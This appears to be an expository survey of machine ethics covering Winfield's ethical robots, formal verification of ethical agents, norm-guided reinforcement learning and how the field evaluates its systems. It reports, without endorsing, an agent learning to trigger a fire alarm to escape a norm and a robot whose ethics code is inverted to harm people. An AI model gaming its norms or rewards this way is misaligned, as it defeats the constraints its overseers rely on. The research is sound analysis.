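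In four experiments with one proxy human, the robot behaved as Asimov's three laws require. It avoided a dangerous place when left to itself, but went there when the human ordered it to. When the human walked towards danger, the robot blocked the way. It did this even when the human had ordered it to go elsewhere, and then carried out the order.

The conditions made success much easier. Four overhead cameras tracked both robots, and the ethical robot could walk more than twice as fast as the proxy. The layer also assumed that the human walks in a straight line and stops when the robot comes within half a metre. Both assumptions were true because the team had programmed the proxy to do this. A person might walk round the robot instead. Of the four conditions for a guarantee, the team supplied true inputs and an accurate model, and tested what the robot did with them.

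Vanderelst and Winfield then added a second human, and the two humans walked towards different dangers. They thought a reasonable robot would first save the human closer to danger and then try to save the other. Their robot instead went to the human further from danger, which they admitted they had not foreseen.

The formula shows why. Suppose the robot can stop the slower human 60 cm from danger or the faster one 30 cm from danger, and that whichever one it ignores walks all the way in. The layer adds up the safety of the two humans:

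| Robot stops | Slower human | Faster human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| the slower human | 0.97 | 0.08 | 1.05 |
| the faster human | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.70 |

The robot therefore goes to the slower human, who could have waited. It compares only single actions, so it never evaluates stopping the faster human first and then the slower one. Some runs still ended well. *Could we make a moral machine?* (Winfield, 2016) includes a clip of the humanoid dilemma captioned "our indecisive robot can save them both".

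Vanderelst and Winfield recommended formal verification, covered in the next section, as a remedy for such surprises. Verification would have caught this one only if someone had thought to specify who should take priority.

The journal version, *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), addresses needless switching. The layer imposes an action only if it scores at least 0.2 more than the next best. In the preprint, the best action had to beat the worst by this margin, which does nothing to stop the robot alternating between two good ones. Taken literally, the new rule also prevents the layer from imposing either of two rescues that score almost the same from the start, so the robot carries on with what it was doing.

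The journal article reports no test with two humans, so it doesn't establish whether the margin stops the dithering. According to the preprint's abstract, the layer enables the robot to prevent the human from coming to harm. The journal abstract limits this claim by adding "in simple test scenarios".

### Changing one line

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) uses the same two humanoids to examine what happens if somebody alters the layer. Its example is a person playing a shell game against a swindler, helped by a robot called Walter that can see through the cups. In the laboratory, two spots on the floor replaced the cups. The experimenters told the robot which spot was correct, while the proxy human had to guess. The robot could do nothing, walk to either spot or point to either spot.

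For each action, the program predicts where the human and the robot will end up and calculates how good the outcome is for the human, *q*ₕ, and for the robot, *q*ₑ. It then combines these two values into one and picks the action with the highest combined value. Vanderelst and Winfield made three versions of the robot by changing only the line of the program that combines the two values.

| Robot | Value it maximises | Human heads for the correct spot | Human heads for the wrong spot |
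|---|---|---|---|
| helpful | *q*ₕ | does nothing | points to the correct spot, and the human goes there |
| competitive | *q*ₑ | takes the correct spot and blocks the human | takes the correct spot and lets the human lose |
| aggressive | −*q*ₕ | points to the wrong spot, and the human goes there | does nothing |

Vanderelst and Winfield called the result "hardly surprising". The proxy human also made the aggressive robot's task easier by always going where the robot pointed. A real person would probably stop following its advice after losing a couple of times.

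They argue from this demonstration that the risk extends beyond shell games. To help people, a robot has to predict what they will do and know what they want, and it would need the same abilities to exploit or injure them. Only the code that scores the outcomes keeps it helpful, and people can change that code. A manufacturer might do so secretly for profit, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions. A user or technician might choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. Worst of all, hackers might change the settings of a whole fleet of driverless cars and use them as weapons.

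Hard-coding the rules would protect against a careless technician, and encryption would slow hackers down, but neither would stop someone determined enough to steal the keys. Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that, even with strong governance, the risks "raise serious doubts over the wisdom" of building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots.

In the paper's 2016 preprint, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots and called for legislation to prevent misuse. Both versions reported the same experiments, so the change was in their judgement of the risks. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and added, "Now I'm not so sure."

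### Is this a problem with ethical robots?

The reversal has little to do with ethics, because any program that picks the highest-scoring option will pick the worst one if someone puts a minus sign in front of the score. A route planner altered in this way would choose the longest route. A driverless car with no explicit ethics still has to detect pedestrians and predict their movements to avoid them, and an attacker could use those predictions to make the car hit them.

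Vanderelst and Winfield anticipated this objection. They accepted that hackers can attack ordinary robots too, but thought it far harder to turn those into weapons. They argued that an explicitly ethical robot's behaviour depends on a few rules, so an attacker knows what to change. This is plausible, but they did not try to corrupt an ordinary robot for comparison. Defenders also benefit from having only a few critical lines of code, because they can inspect them and protect them from changes. For this reason, Bringsjord's group wanted to put its ethical controls in hardware that could not be altered.

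A better reason to single out this design is the layer's power over the robot. Arkin's governor restrains the robot's controller. If somebody disables the governor, the robot does whatever its controller proposes, which is harmless if the controller is. The Ethical Layer can also impose its own actions, which it must do to rescue anyone, but this means a corrupted layer could make an otherwise harmless robot dangerous. A component that can only block actions carries less of this risk.

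The two versions of the paper also differ on what should happen when a robot cannot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server. In the 2016 version the robot would shut down, whereas in the 2018 version it would carry on without its explicit ethics. Carrying on is safer for a car in the middle of a motorway, but it lets attackers switch the ethics off simply by blocking the connection.

Winfield repeated the argument in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which eight machine ethicists and commentators each answer critics of the field. He described the change as "less than one line of code" and the ethical rules as a "single point of vulnerability". Two of his co-authors were less worried about misuse in general. Adam Poulsen wrote that possible intentional misuse is not a good reason to stop research. Erica Neely pointed out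 that a person can hurt somebody by dropping a heavy object from a window, yet nobody tries to make all objects light.

Poulsen and Neely were responding to other critics, and neither addressed Winfield's claim that ethical robots are unusually vulnerable. Winfield does not want research to stop, so he disagrees with them mainly about use in the real world. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, defend building such machines but would replace blanket arguments with questions about which kind of machine suits which context. This seems the right way to treat the hacking argument, because a corrupted pill reminder could harm one patient, while a corrupted update to a fleet of cars could kill thousands of people.

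### From ethical robots to transparent ones

Winfield still valued ethical robots as a way to study what moral behaviour requires. In 2019 he told the critics that for any ethical robots that left the laboratory, he would want public consultation first, then tougher verification and validation than for other robots, and closer regulation once they were in use. He doubted that ethical behaviour would itself make people trust a robot, and noted that nobody had run field trials to test this.

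He had more confidence in explanation. In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, he wrote that an elderly person should be able to ask a care robot "why did you just do that?" and get an answer in plain language. A robot with explicit ethics should also be able to say what it would do if the person fell. A consequence engine is well suited to the second question because it could simulate the fall and report the action it would choose. Vanderelst and Winfield's 2016 design included a module to justify the robot's choices to people, but they did not build the module.

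Winfield also belonged to the British working group that drafted BS 8611, a 2016 standard that guides the ethical design and application of robots. In Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics*, he said that standards make products safer and give people confidence in them. He later chaired the group behind IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems.

In his 2025 talk, whose title advises against making ethical robots, Winfield said that the ethics of the people who develop and use robots was a much more pressing concern than ethics for robots. Driverless cars and smart toys were already arriving, while he thought real-world ethical robots were unlikely for some years.

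## What has been formally verified about ethical machines?

Vanderelst and Winfield recommended formal verification after their humanoid went to the wrong person. By then a group around the computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, at the University of Liverpool and later at Manchester, had been verifying ethical agents for about three years. Bringsjord wanted a robot to find a proof before each action, whereas Dennis and Fisher check a program before anyone uses it, against every combination of inputs they allow for. Their results are proofs, but almost all of them concern how a program chooses among options that something else has already described to it.

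### An aircraft with no good options

The group's earliest ethical agent controls an uncrewed aircraft. Fisher and others had already used model checking to test whether such an agent follows the Rules of the Air, which pilots must obey. But a good pilot will break those rules to save a life. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues therefore designed an agent that may break a rule if every alternative is worse (*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, 2013).

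The agent has "beliefs", which are statements in its memory such as "the brakes have failed", and they can be false. In normal flight it uses plans that obey the Rules of the Air, and the group assumed that these are ethical. If no plan fits the situation, or the current one isn't working, the agent asks a separate planner for new ones. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, which people have ranked in advance for each phase of flight. Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, a set of slides, gives the clearest version of the rule for comparing two plans:

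- A plan that violates no concern is better than one that does.
- Otherwise, ignore any concern that both plans violate, and compare the worst remaining one on each side. The plan with the less serious one is better.
- If those are equally serious, the plan that violates fewer concerns is better.

In one emergency, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner produces three plans. A higher rank means a more serious concern.

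| Plan | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| turn left | damage to own aircraft (1), damage to runway lights (2) |
| turn right | damage to own aircraft (1), hitting a person (3) |
| continue straight on | hitting a manned aircraft (4) |

Both turns might damage the aircraft, so the agent ignores that concern when it compares them. Runway lights matter less than a person, so turning left is better than turning right. The agent turns left, because this is also better than going straight on: the worst concern has rank 2 for turning left and rank 4 for going straight on.

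This is surely the right answer, but the rule ignores how likely a collision is and how bad it would be. If something blocked the way to the left, the agent would turn right, towards the person, because the rule ranks hitting a manned aircraft as worse. It would do so even if that aircraft had almost cleared the runway.

The proof concerns a different emergency, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder remains on a collision course. The planner then suggests turning left, making an emergency landing or returning to base. The model checker examined every order in which the agent might try these plans, allowing each plan to work or fail and the intruder to appear or vanish at any time. The check covered only 54 states and took less than half a minute for each property. It confirmed that whenever the agent chose a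 plan that violated some concern, every untried plan violated one at least as serious.

From this, Dennis and colleagues concluded in 2013 that "the agent will always make the most ethical choices". The 2016 journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, adds the qualification that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

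The qualification matters because the agent relies on the planner's labels. The 2013 study had no general planner, and the group instead wrote the answers by hand for each emergency. If a real planner overlooked the member of staff on the runway, turning right would seem to risk only the aircraft, while turning left would seem to risk the aircraft and the lights. The agent would turn right and might kill someone, but this would not violate the property the group proved, because the agent didn't know that the plan was unethical.

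The ranking can also be wrong. In the 2013 paper's program listing for the brake failure, the four ranks are in reverse order, making hitting a manned aircraft the least serious concern. This is probably a misprint, since the paper's text and its other listing put the most serious concern at the top. An agent with the reversed ranks would drive straight at the manned aircraft. If the property were only "the agent follows its ranking", a model checker would report no error. The properties that the group checked for the intruder name each concern individually. Similar properties for the brake failure would expose the mistake, unless whoever wrote them had copied it from the program.

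The group later ran checks that depend even less on the ranking. In one, described in Dennis's slides, they fixed the consequences of several emergency landings and varied which landing sites were available. The aircraft landed on a road only when no field was available, and a pilot can judge whether that is right without knowing the ranking.

### Proof and probability on a small grid

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield then applied the method to the consequence engine from Bristol. They wrote a new version of it that chooses actions with a selection function. Each predicted outcome has a severity score, as in Winfield's thought experiment: 0 for safety, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. For any action *a*, let *S*ₕ(*a*) be the total severity of the outcomes predicted for humans, and *S*ᵣ(*a*) the total for the robot. The function works in two steps:

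1. Keep only the actions with the lowest *S*ₕ.
2. Of these, keep only the actions with the lowest *S*ᵣ.

The robot's ordinary controller then picks whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal. An invented example uses the paper's scores:

| Action | Prediction | *S*ₕ | *S*ᵣ |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay put | the human falls into the hole | 10 | 0 |
| block the human's path | they collide | 4 | 4 |
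| cut across the hole | they collide and the robot falls in | 4 | 14 |

The first step removes "stay put", although it is the safest action for the robot. The second step removes "cut across the hole", so the robot blocks the human's path. No benefit to the robot can outweigh harm to a human, because the function uses the robot's score only to break ties. But it adds together harms to different humans. Three collisions score 12 and one fall scores 10, so with these numbers the engine would let one person fall into the hole to avoid bumping into three others.

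To verify the engine by itself, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield gave it four abstract actions. For each action, the engine could receive any combination of four predictions: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. The model checker covered all 65,536 (2¹⁶) combinations. The engine selected an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action had the same prediction. It selected an action predicted to put the robot in the hole only if every alternative was predicted to do the same or to harm a human. The engine therefore follows its order of priorities whatever predictions it receives.

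They also put the engine in a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot and two humans start along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square in a straight line, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. Using the model checker, they confirmed that the robot always reaches its goal, but they couldn't prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because one sometimes falls in. Using PRISM, a second model checker that calculates probabilities, they found that the first human never falls in and that the second falls in with probability 0.71875.

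These results are consistent because the proof about priorities concerns the engine's choice given its predictions, while the probability concerns what happens to the humans. When the second human is about to fall, the hole lies between that human and the robot. The robot can't reach the human in a straight line without falling in first, so every available action gets the same predicted score for the human, 10. The engine correctly rates the actions equally, and the human falls in.

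The robot's own opening move puts it in this position. Neither human is in danger at the start, so the engine rates all the safe squares as equally good. The controller picks the one nearest the goal, which is in the far corner, behind the hole. The engine evaluates only one action ahead, so it cannot detect that this move will make a later rescue impossible. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield listed this among the limits of their system. Each choice is the best of those available, but a robot that waited near the humans for one more step might have saved both.

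The group proved that whenever the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, the human never ended up in the hole. This held for both humans, which surprised the group a little, since both might need rescuing at the same moment. Whenever both did, the robot had no safe path to the second human. The property therefore doesn't cover the situations in which humans fell.

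The probabilities depend heavily on the grid. Since the first human never falls in, at least one human is safe in every run on the grid, and both are safe in 28% of runs. In the laboratory, at least one was safe in 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can cross the whole arena in one step. The figure of 0.71875 is exact for the grid, but it does not estimate how often a real robot would fail.

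### If the robot believes

Most of these properties have the form "if the agent believes *p*, it chooses *q*", not "if *p* is true, *q* happens". In slides, Dennis illustrates the method with a vehicle that can have two beliefs, that there is an obstacle and that there is a path. The model checker goes through all four combinations of having or lacking these beliefs, and the vehicle tries to stop in each one where it believes there is an obstacle. The method doesn't require a model of roads, weather or pedestrians, because the world can affect the agent's decisions only by changing its beliefs.

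In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues aim to show that an agent acts "for the right reasons", since they accept that no proof can guarantee good results in an unpredictable world. This is an honest guarantee because it includes the condition on which it depends. It is also useful after an accident, because investigators who trusted the proof could set aside the reasoning and look for a fault in the sensors or the simulator.

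But the guarantee covers only how the vehicle responds to obstacles it detects. If somebody tapes over its camera, it won't detect any, so it can run people over without ever breaking the rule about stopping for an obstacle. Dennis and Fisher recommended in 2018 that designers separate the part of a system that gathers evidence from the part that reasons about it, so that people can verify the reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence. In practice, verifying the accuracy of the evidence is likely to be much harder, and model checking of this kind doesn't attempt it.

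### Checking the program that runs the robot

The 2015 proofs also had the weakness that they verified a different program from the one the robot ran. The Bristol robot ran Python code that scored each action with a weighted sum, while the verified version was a new Java program that followed the abstract description of the engine. To verify the code that a robot really uses, Bremner and colleagues wrote the decision-making part of a Nao robot's ethical layer in a restricted style of Python, which their software converts automatically into a form that the model checker can search. Because the checker still searches a model of the code, they recommended one that works directly on Python for full assurance.

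They used Asimov's three laws as the ethical code because the laws are familiar, not because they thought them adequate. The robot's controller proposes tasks and a simulator predicts their results. If every task would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points at which the robot could intercept the human. The decision module then compares the tasks in pairs, first on the human's safety, then on obedience and last on the robot's own safety.

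The group proved a property for each law. For the third, if the robot chooses a task that is more dangerous for itself than some alternative, then that alternative is worse for the human or takes the robot further from its orders. The difficulty of checking such properties grew very quickly:

| Tasks to choose from | Assumptions about comparisons | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|---|
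| two | none | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| three | none | unknown | abandoned after a week |
| three | consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

"Consistent" means that if task A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Without this assumption, the checker has to consider cases in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The robot then finds no best task and does nothing, so the group could not prove that the robot always chooses a task. They argued informally that real distances can't produce such a cycle. They also pointed to a method for detecting, while a robot runs, when the world departs from the assumptions behind a proof.

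They considered three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. In their experiments, however, the robot compared five (two objects in the arena and three interception points). This is a small gap. The rule selects a task only if it beats each of the others, so a short proof on paper should cover any number of tasks. The checker adds evidence that the program follows the rule.

A larger gap is that the proof takes the result of each comparison as an input. Python code calculates how far the human would be from danger, and it treats two tasks as equally good if both leave the human further from danger than a set threshold, which was 1.5 metres in most of the experiments. If the threshold were one centimetre, the robot would ignore almost all danger to the human, and every proof would still hold. Bremner and colleagues acknowledged that the robot's ethics lie partly in these thresholds,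 and they valued that people can inspect them.

The group also ran the robot in much the same tests as Vanderelst and Winfield's with a single proxy human. It blocked the proxy's way to danger, although it arrived from the side because its simulator's estimates of the walking times were inaccurate. It recovered by replanning about once a second. The proof doesn't cover this recovery, so the evidence for it comes from the trials. Bremner and colleagues described the result as "what is believed to be the first formally verified ethical robot", with a footnote limiting the demonstration to a simple laboratory test. More precisely, they verified the robot's ethical decision module.

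Other researchers have used a different kind of proof for similar purposes. *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties* starts from an ethical rule that ranks conflicting moral rules and derives logical properties from it. Proving that an agent's behaviour has these properties shows that the agent follows the ethical rule. This also leaves open whether the ethical rule is a good one.

### Teaching norms to a learning agent

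People wrote the decision rules of all these agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns a policy, which determines what it does in each situation, by trying out actions and receiving rewards. Researchers at TU Wien in Vienna have tried to keep such agents within explicit norms, and they test them on the video game Pac-Man. The player normally earns extra points by eating ghosts, but the "vegan" version forbids this.

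In 2021, Emery Neufeld and colleagues introduced a supervisor separate from the learning agent. It translates the game state and the norms into a deontic logic that allows exceptions. In Neufeld's example from traffic law, a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A theorem prover works out which actions are forbidden, and the supervisor removes them. If every action breaks some norm, the supervisor recommends those that break the norms least.

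Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used the same supervisor during training to punish the agent whenever the prover could show that its action was forbidden. Neufeld balanced the punishment against the game score in two ways, by adding them together with weights and by ranking them. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, both methods produced the same best policy, and the size of the punishment did not matter. The norms required Pac-Man to be "benevolent" and defined what that means, and the agent learned to behave like the vegan player.

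The "provable" in the title applies to single actions, since the prover shows that a given action in a given state breaks the norms. The evidence that the trained agent avoids such actions comes from experiments in one game. The supervisor can still block forbidden actions if it stays in place after training, but without it people have to trust what the agent has learned. The agent also goes unpunished whenever the prover lacks a fact it needs. Missing information likewise made the prohibitions in Arkin's governor less strict.

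Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, built a filter for the same game that handles broken duties better than standard deontic logic does. In one of their test cases, a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. In standard deontic logic, a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the original rule. They instead give each obligation a level of importance and a penalty for breaking it, and a solver looks for the outcome with the smallest penalties, starting at the most important level. Their Pac-Man performed about as well as earlier norm-guided players and, in their judgement, behaved more ethically.

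An agent trained to maximise reward may also find a way around a norm without breaking it, which *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls "norm avoidance". In an invented example, a delivery robot must stay out of a ward unless the fire alarm is ringing, but its shortest route goes through the ward. The robot could learn to set off the alarm. A check for violations would find none, because the robot would comply with the norm at every moment. The paper proposes recording whether the agent was responsible for the norm ceasing to apply, and penalising it if so. This would close this loophole but require a new and difficult judgement about responsibility.

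*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues against teaching ethics through rewards. Rewards attach numbers to outcomes, so they favour ethical theories that judge actions only by their consequences. The paper instead develops a separate ethics module that reasons about norms and guides the learning agent.

### The house that would not evacuate

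In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) question what they had been proving and ask which properties an ethical machine should have in the first place. Ideally it would always do the right thing, but many dilemmas have no agreed right answer. A common response is to ask stakeholders, the people whom the system affects, for their values and priorities, write these down and have the stakeholders approve them. A program that follows what they approved might then seem correct by construction, with nothing left to verify.

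Their counterexample is a smart home they had programmed with the principle of double effect, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord had also used. This principle permits an action only if the total value of its consequences is positive and no bad consequence is the means to a good one. In the home's program, having the lights on has a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a value of +10. In the counterexample, a fire breaks out one night.

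| What the house does | What follows | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | people stay in danger | 0 |
| starts an evacuation | people can't see to leave | 0 |
| turns on the lights | people can see but have no signal to leave | −1 |
| does both | people leave and are safe | +9 |

Doing both is obviously right, but the principle forbids it because a bad thing would be the means to a good one. The lights have a negative value because they use a little electricity, and people reach safety because the lights let them see their way out. The principle doesn't permit any of the other options either, because none has a positive total, so the occupants are left to burn.

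Each entry in this model looks sensible. Most people would accept that wasting electricity is slightly bad and that safety is much more important, and they would probably sign off on the model. Dennis and Fisher had not foreseen the result because they hadn't fully grasped the principle's conditions. The problem with the lights would not arise in daylight, so a daytime test could miss it.

The developers could not agree on how to fix the model. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights being on. The lights would then be neutral, the cost would no longer be a means to safety, and the house would be allowed to evacuate. This solves the problem, although the fire, the lights and the electricity bill are the same as before. A guarantee that rests on this principle therefore depends on how somebody chose to divide events into causes and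 effects.

Dennis and Fisher conclude that an ethical machine needs two kinds of check. The first establishes that the program follows its ethical theory, usually by showing that it always picks the least bad option. Their proofs about the grid and the Nao robot are of this kind, and they state that the Nao proofs did not validate the preferences behind them. The second tests whether the theory and its values are right, using scenarios with a known answer, such as "in a fire, the house always evacuates, by day or night". The landing sites for the uncrewed aircraft are an example of this second check.

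The argument rests on a single example, which is enough to refute the claim that sign-off guarantees correctness. Stakeholders are still needed to decide what the house should do in each scenario. People are probably better at judging a concrete outcome than a list of values and causal rules, so it would make sense to ask them to sign off the scenarios as well. But scenarios can't settle a dilemma people disagree about, and they help only if someone thinks of the right ones.

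### Norms that change

Verification remains an active part of machine ethics. A recent method by Ghosh and Smith, cited in *Formal Raising*, uses model checking to analyse an uncrewed aircraft again, this time with changing surroundings and several agents. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) addresses decisions based on risk, which the all-or-nothing concerns of the 2013 aircraft left out. It represents these decisions as Petri nets, mathematical diagrams in which tokens move from place to place and which can be analysed with established methods. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) also considers uncertainty.

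Researchers in this area have an annual workshop in Manchester, Formal Ethical Agents and Robots, whose topics include specifying and verifying ethical behaviour. Robophilosophy's *Formal Ethical Agents and Robots* (2024) announced the first workshop for 11 November 2024. The second took place a year later, and the organisers scheduled a third for 3 November 2026.

In January 2026, about twenty years after the symposium that launched the field, Dennis and Fisher also helped to organise a workshop in Singapore. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues report in *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop* that reviewers accepted 11 of the 23 submissions. The aim was to bring formal methods together with research on ethics that emerges among AI systems without anyone specifying it. One invited speaker, Elizaveta Tennant, argued that learning alone is not enough, because an AI may mimic moral behaviour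 without understanding what is at stake. Tennant proposed combining generative AI with methods that people can verify.

Emergent or adaptable ethics would be harder to verify than anything described so far, because a proof applies only to the norms a program contained when it was checked. According to the website of the second Manchester workshop (FEAR, 2025), keynote speaker Marina De Vos presented a way for systems to revise their norms while running, arguing that fixed rules soon become irrelevant. The other keynote speaker, Vivek Nallur, proposed tuning a robot's character to the place where it works, because ethical requirements differ so much between regions.

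To address this problem, Dennis and Fisher suggested in 2024 that a system which learns its users' values could record them as explicit rules, recheck itself against standard scenarios and raise an alarm if the new values conflict with ordinary ethics. The system would have to do these checks quickly, but in 2019 a desktop computer needed about three days to check one property of a robot with three tasks to choose from.

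## How did the field as a whole test its claims?

The systems described so far are among the better-tested in machine ethics. Tolmeijer and colleagues at the University of Zurich surveyed the field in 2020 and reported that over half of authors had evaluated their system only informally or not at all. The rest either tested their systems or proved something about them, and hardly any two teams used the same test.

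### What counted as an evaluation

The Zurich group searched eight databases for "implementation" together with terms such as "machine ethics" and "robot ethics". They got 706 results, presumably with some duplicates, and kept 37. They then followed up related work and other papers by the same first authors until they found nothing new. They ended up with 49 papers describing 48 machines.

A paper qualified if it presented an ethical machine in enough detail for someone to build it and had ethical behaviour as its main subject. Purely theoretical papers did not qualify. If several papers described the same system, the group kept the most detailed one. This may make the field look slightly worse than it was, since researchers sometimes describe a system in one paper and test it in another. As a check, the group sent its classifications to 45 authors. Eighteen replied, and the group changed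 its entries for four papers.

They sorted evaluations into four classes. In a test, researchers compare the machine's output with the answers of experts or members of the public, or with a set of laws. A proof uses a model checker or a logical derivation. In an informal evaluation, researchers work through example scenarios or just state that the results look reasonable. The last class is for papers with no evaluation. The table shows how many entries fell into each class and where the survey put some of the systems from earlier sections.

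| Evaluation | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11 | W.D., the Andersons' early program |
| informal | 14 | Arkin's ethical governor; an eldercare system by the Andersons (example scenarios in both cases) |
| test | 15 | MedEthEx and GenEth (against experts); the Bristol e-pucks and humanoids (against laws) |
| proof | 9 | the double-effect program (logical derivation); the uncrewed aircraft and the verified consequence engine (model checker) |
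| test and proof | 1 | a program that learns the public's preferences about driverless cars |

There are 50 entries because one paper describes two systems. These counts come from the survey's table and differ slightly from its text. In the table, exactly half of the entries have no evaluation or an informal one, and tests clearly outnumber proofs among the rest. According to the text, the first group is over half and the rest divide about equally between tests and proofs.

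The classes record the kind of evidence, not its strength. Arkin's team described two scenarios in detail, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran their double-effect program on two trolley cases. In both projects, the people who built the program also wrote the cases. Yet the first counts as informal and the second as proof, because the second used a theorem prover to do the reasoning. Tolmeijer and colleagues recognised this difficulty. They noted that logicians often regard a proof as part of building a system, not as a way of evaluating it, and wrote that somebody still has to check that the system acts as expected in different cases.

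The tests vary just as much. The survey explains the "laws" standard with examples such as the laws of war, but for the two Bristol robots the standard is presumably Asimov's laws, which come from short stories. The class also doesn't show how a test turned out, so the e-pucks are listed as tested even though they saved neither proxy human in 14 of 33 runs.

Most papers specified their idea, but few gave details of the implementation and source code was rare, so outsiders would usually have had to rebuild a system from its description to check a result. Only 27% of the systems processed their input automatically. For the rest, a person had to prepare the input in some way, for example by turning a patient's refusal into a row of scores. Tests of these systems began after somebody had decided what the morally relevant facts were, so they did not test whether the machine could find those facts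 itself, which is the first of the four conditions for a guarantee.

### Has evaluation improved?

Later surveys counted different things, so none of them gives a figure that we can set beside the 50% from 2020.

Vivek Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, from the same year, discusses selected projects and gives no totals. Nallur found researchers using set dilemmas as a substitute for validation. These are a weak test, because the researchers choose both the dilemma and the answer, and people often disagree about the right answer. Nallur pointed out that nobody had tried MedEthEx with users in a real setting. He saw no way to reassure people about a robot's principles without careful experiments.

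Experiments had become more common by 2024, when *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed work on learning agents. From 605 search results, the review analysed 62 papers according to its introduction, or 48 according to its account of the selection. It lists 28 papers as empirical and six as containing a mathematical proof, with some papers in both groups. Experiments were more common partly because a learning agent needs an environment to learn in, and researchers can then report how it behaved there.

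Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers generally compared their ethical agent with one that made no attempt to represent ethics, which is a weak test. If one agent loses points for walking across a flower bed and another doesn't, the first will almost certainly trample fewer flowers. This shows that the penalty works, but not whether it works better than simply blocking off the flower beds, or whether flowers were the right thing to worry about.

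Few teams shared a test setting either. The only type of example that had really caught on was the fair sharing of resources, in settings from simple foraging games to the distribution of water among several communities. Vegan Pac-Man appeared in two papers. Four papers, all from the same team, used a "public civility game", in which agents should put rubbish in a bin and not throw it at one another. Vishwanath and colleagues also found it hard to see what was specifically ethical about many of the examples, such as a robot chef that learned to cook meals its owner would like.

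*Computational Machine Ethics*, a broader survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), found no standard metric. Many researchers set their own criteria and ran experiments on scenarios they had designed, and many papers still had no evaluation. Zhong and colleagues aimed for a representative survey rather than a complete one, so they did not give proportions for the field. They cited one clear advance, the Nao robot whose decision module Bremner and colleagues both verified and tested in the laboratory. Only one of the 50 entries in the 2020 table had combined a test with a proof.

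Krah and Tröschel published a further survey of implementations, *Trends and challenges in machine ethics*, in 2026. The surveys up to 2025 suggest that researchers now run more experiments and that the best projects use more than one method, but they give no evidence that anyone can yet tell which of two ethical machines is better.

### Why there is no shared test

*Benchmarking Machine Ethics* (Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, 2026) describes machine ethics as a field of small prototypes and toy examples. It calls for something like the shared test sets that have helped other parts of AI make rapid progress. Researchers in image recognition could all run their programs on the same labelled pictures in the ImageNet collection and compare scores, and theorem provers have had a common library of thousands of problems.

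Researchers have tried to build test sets for machine ethics. In 2018 a team that included Dennis and Slavkovik collected examples from the public, but these were in ordinary English, so no program could use them directly. Others have written dilemmas for an eldercare robot and built a simulated electricity grid in which agents have to distribute energy ethically. Dennis and colleagues knew of no such set in use outside the team that made it, and they give four reasons why a common benchmark is difficult.

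Researchers seldom specify which ability they are testing. For example, a chatbot asked to turn a photo of a user's ex-partner into pornography may correctly judge that this is wrong and then do it anyway. Most ethical benchmarks for language models measure this judgement and not whether the chatbot refuses, which is what matters to the ex-partner.

A benchmark should also specify whether the machine is advising or acting. In an example from earlier work on moral reasoning, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without it. Carla has some in her house, but Hal has no permission to go in. People may reasonably hold a robot that breaks in by itself to a different standard from a program that advises Hal to break in, because the program leaves the decision to him.

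The next problem is which features of a situation the machine should take into account, and whether it can give them as reasons. Dennis and colleagues think it should give its reasons, partly because people can then recognise a competent decision even if they disagree with it. But existing systems take very different features into account and need their input in different forms. A missed dose of medicine would have to be converted into a row of scores for MedEthEx, a set of formulas for a theorem prover, positions on a floor for the consequence engine and a paragraph of text for a language model. Whoever converts the case also decides what to include, so the versions given to two machines could pose different moral problems.

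Many moral questions have no single correct answer, especially across cultures. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a benchmark should allow a range of acceptable outcomes, and perhaps assess the reasons a machine gives.

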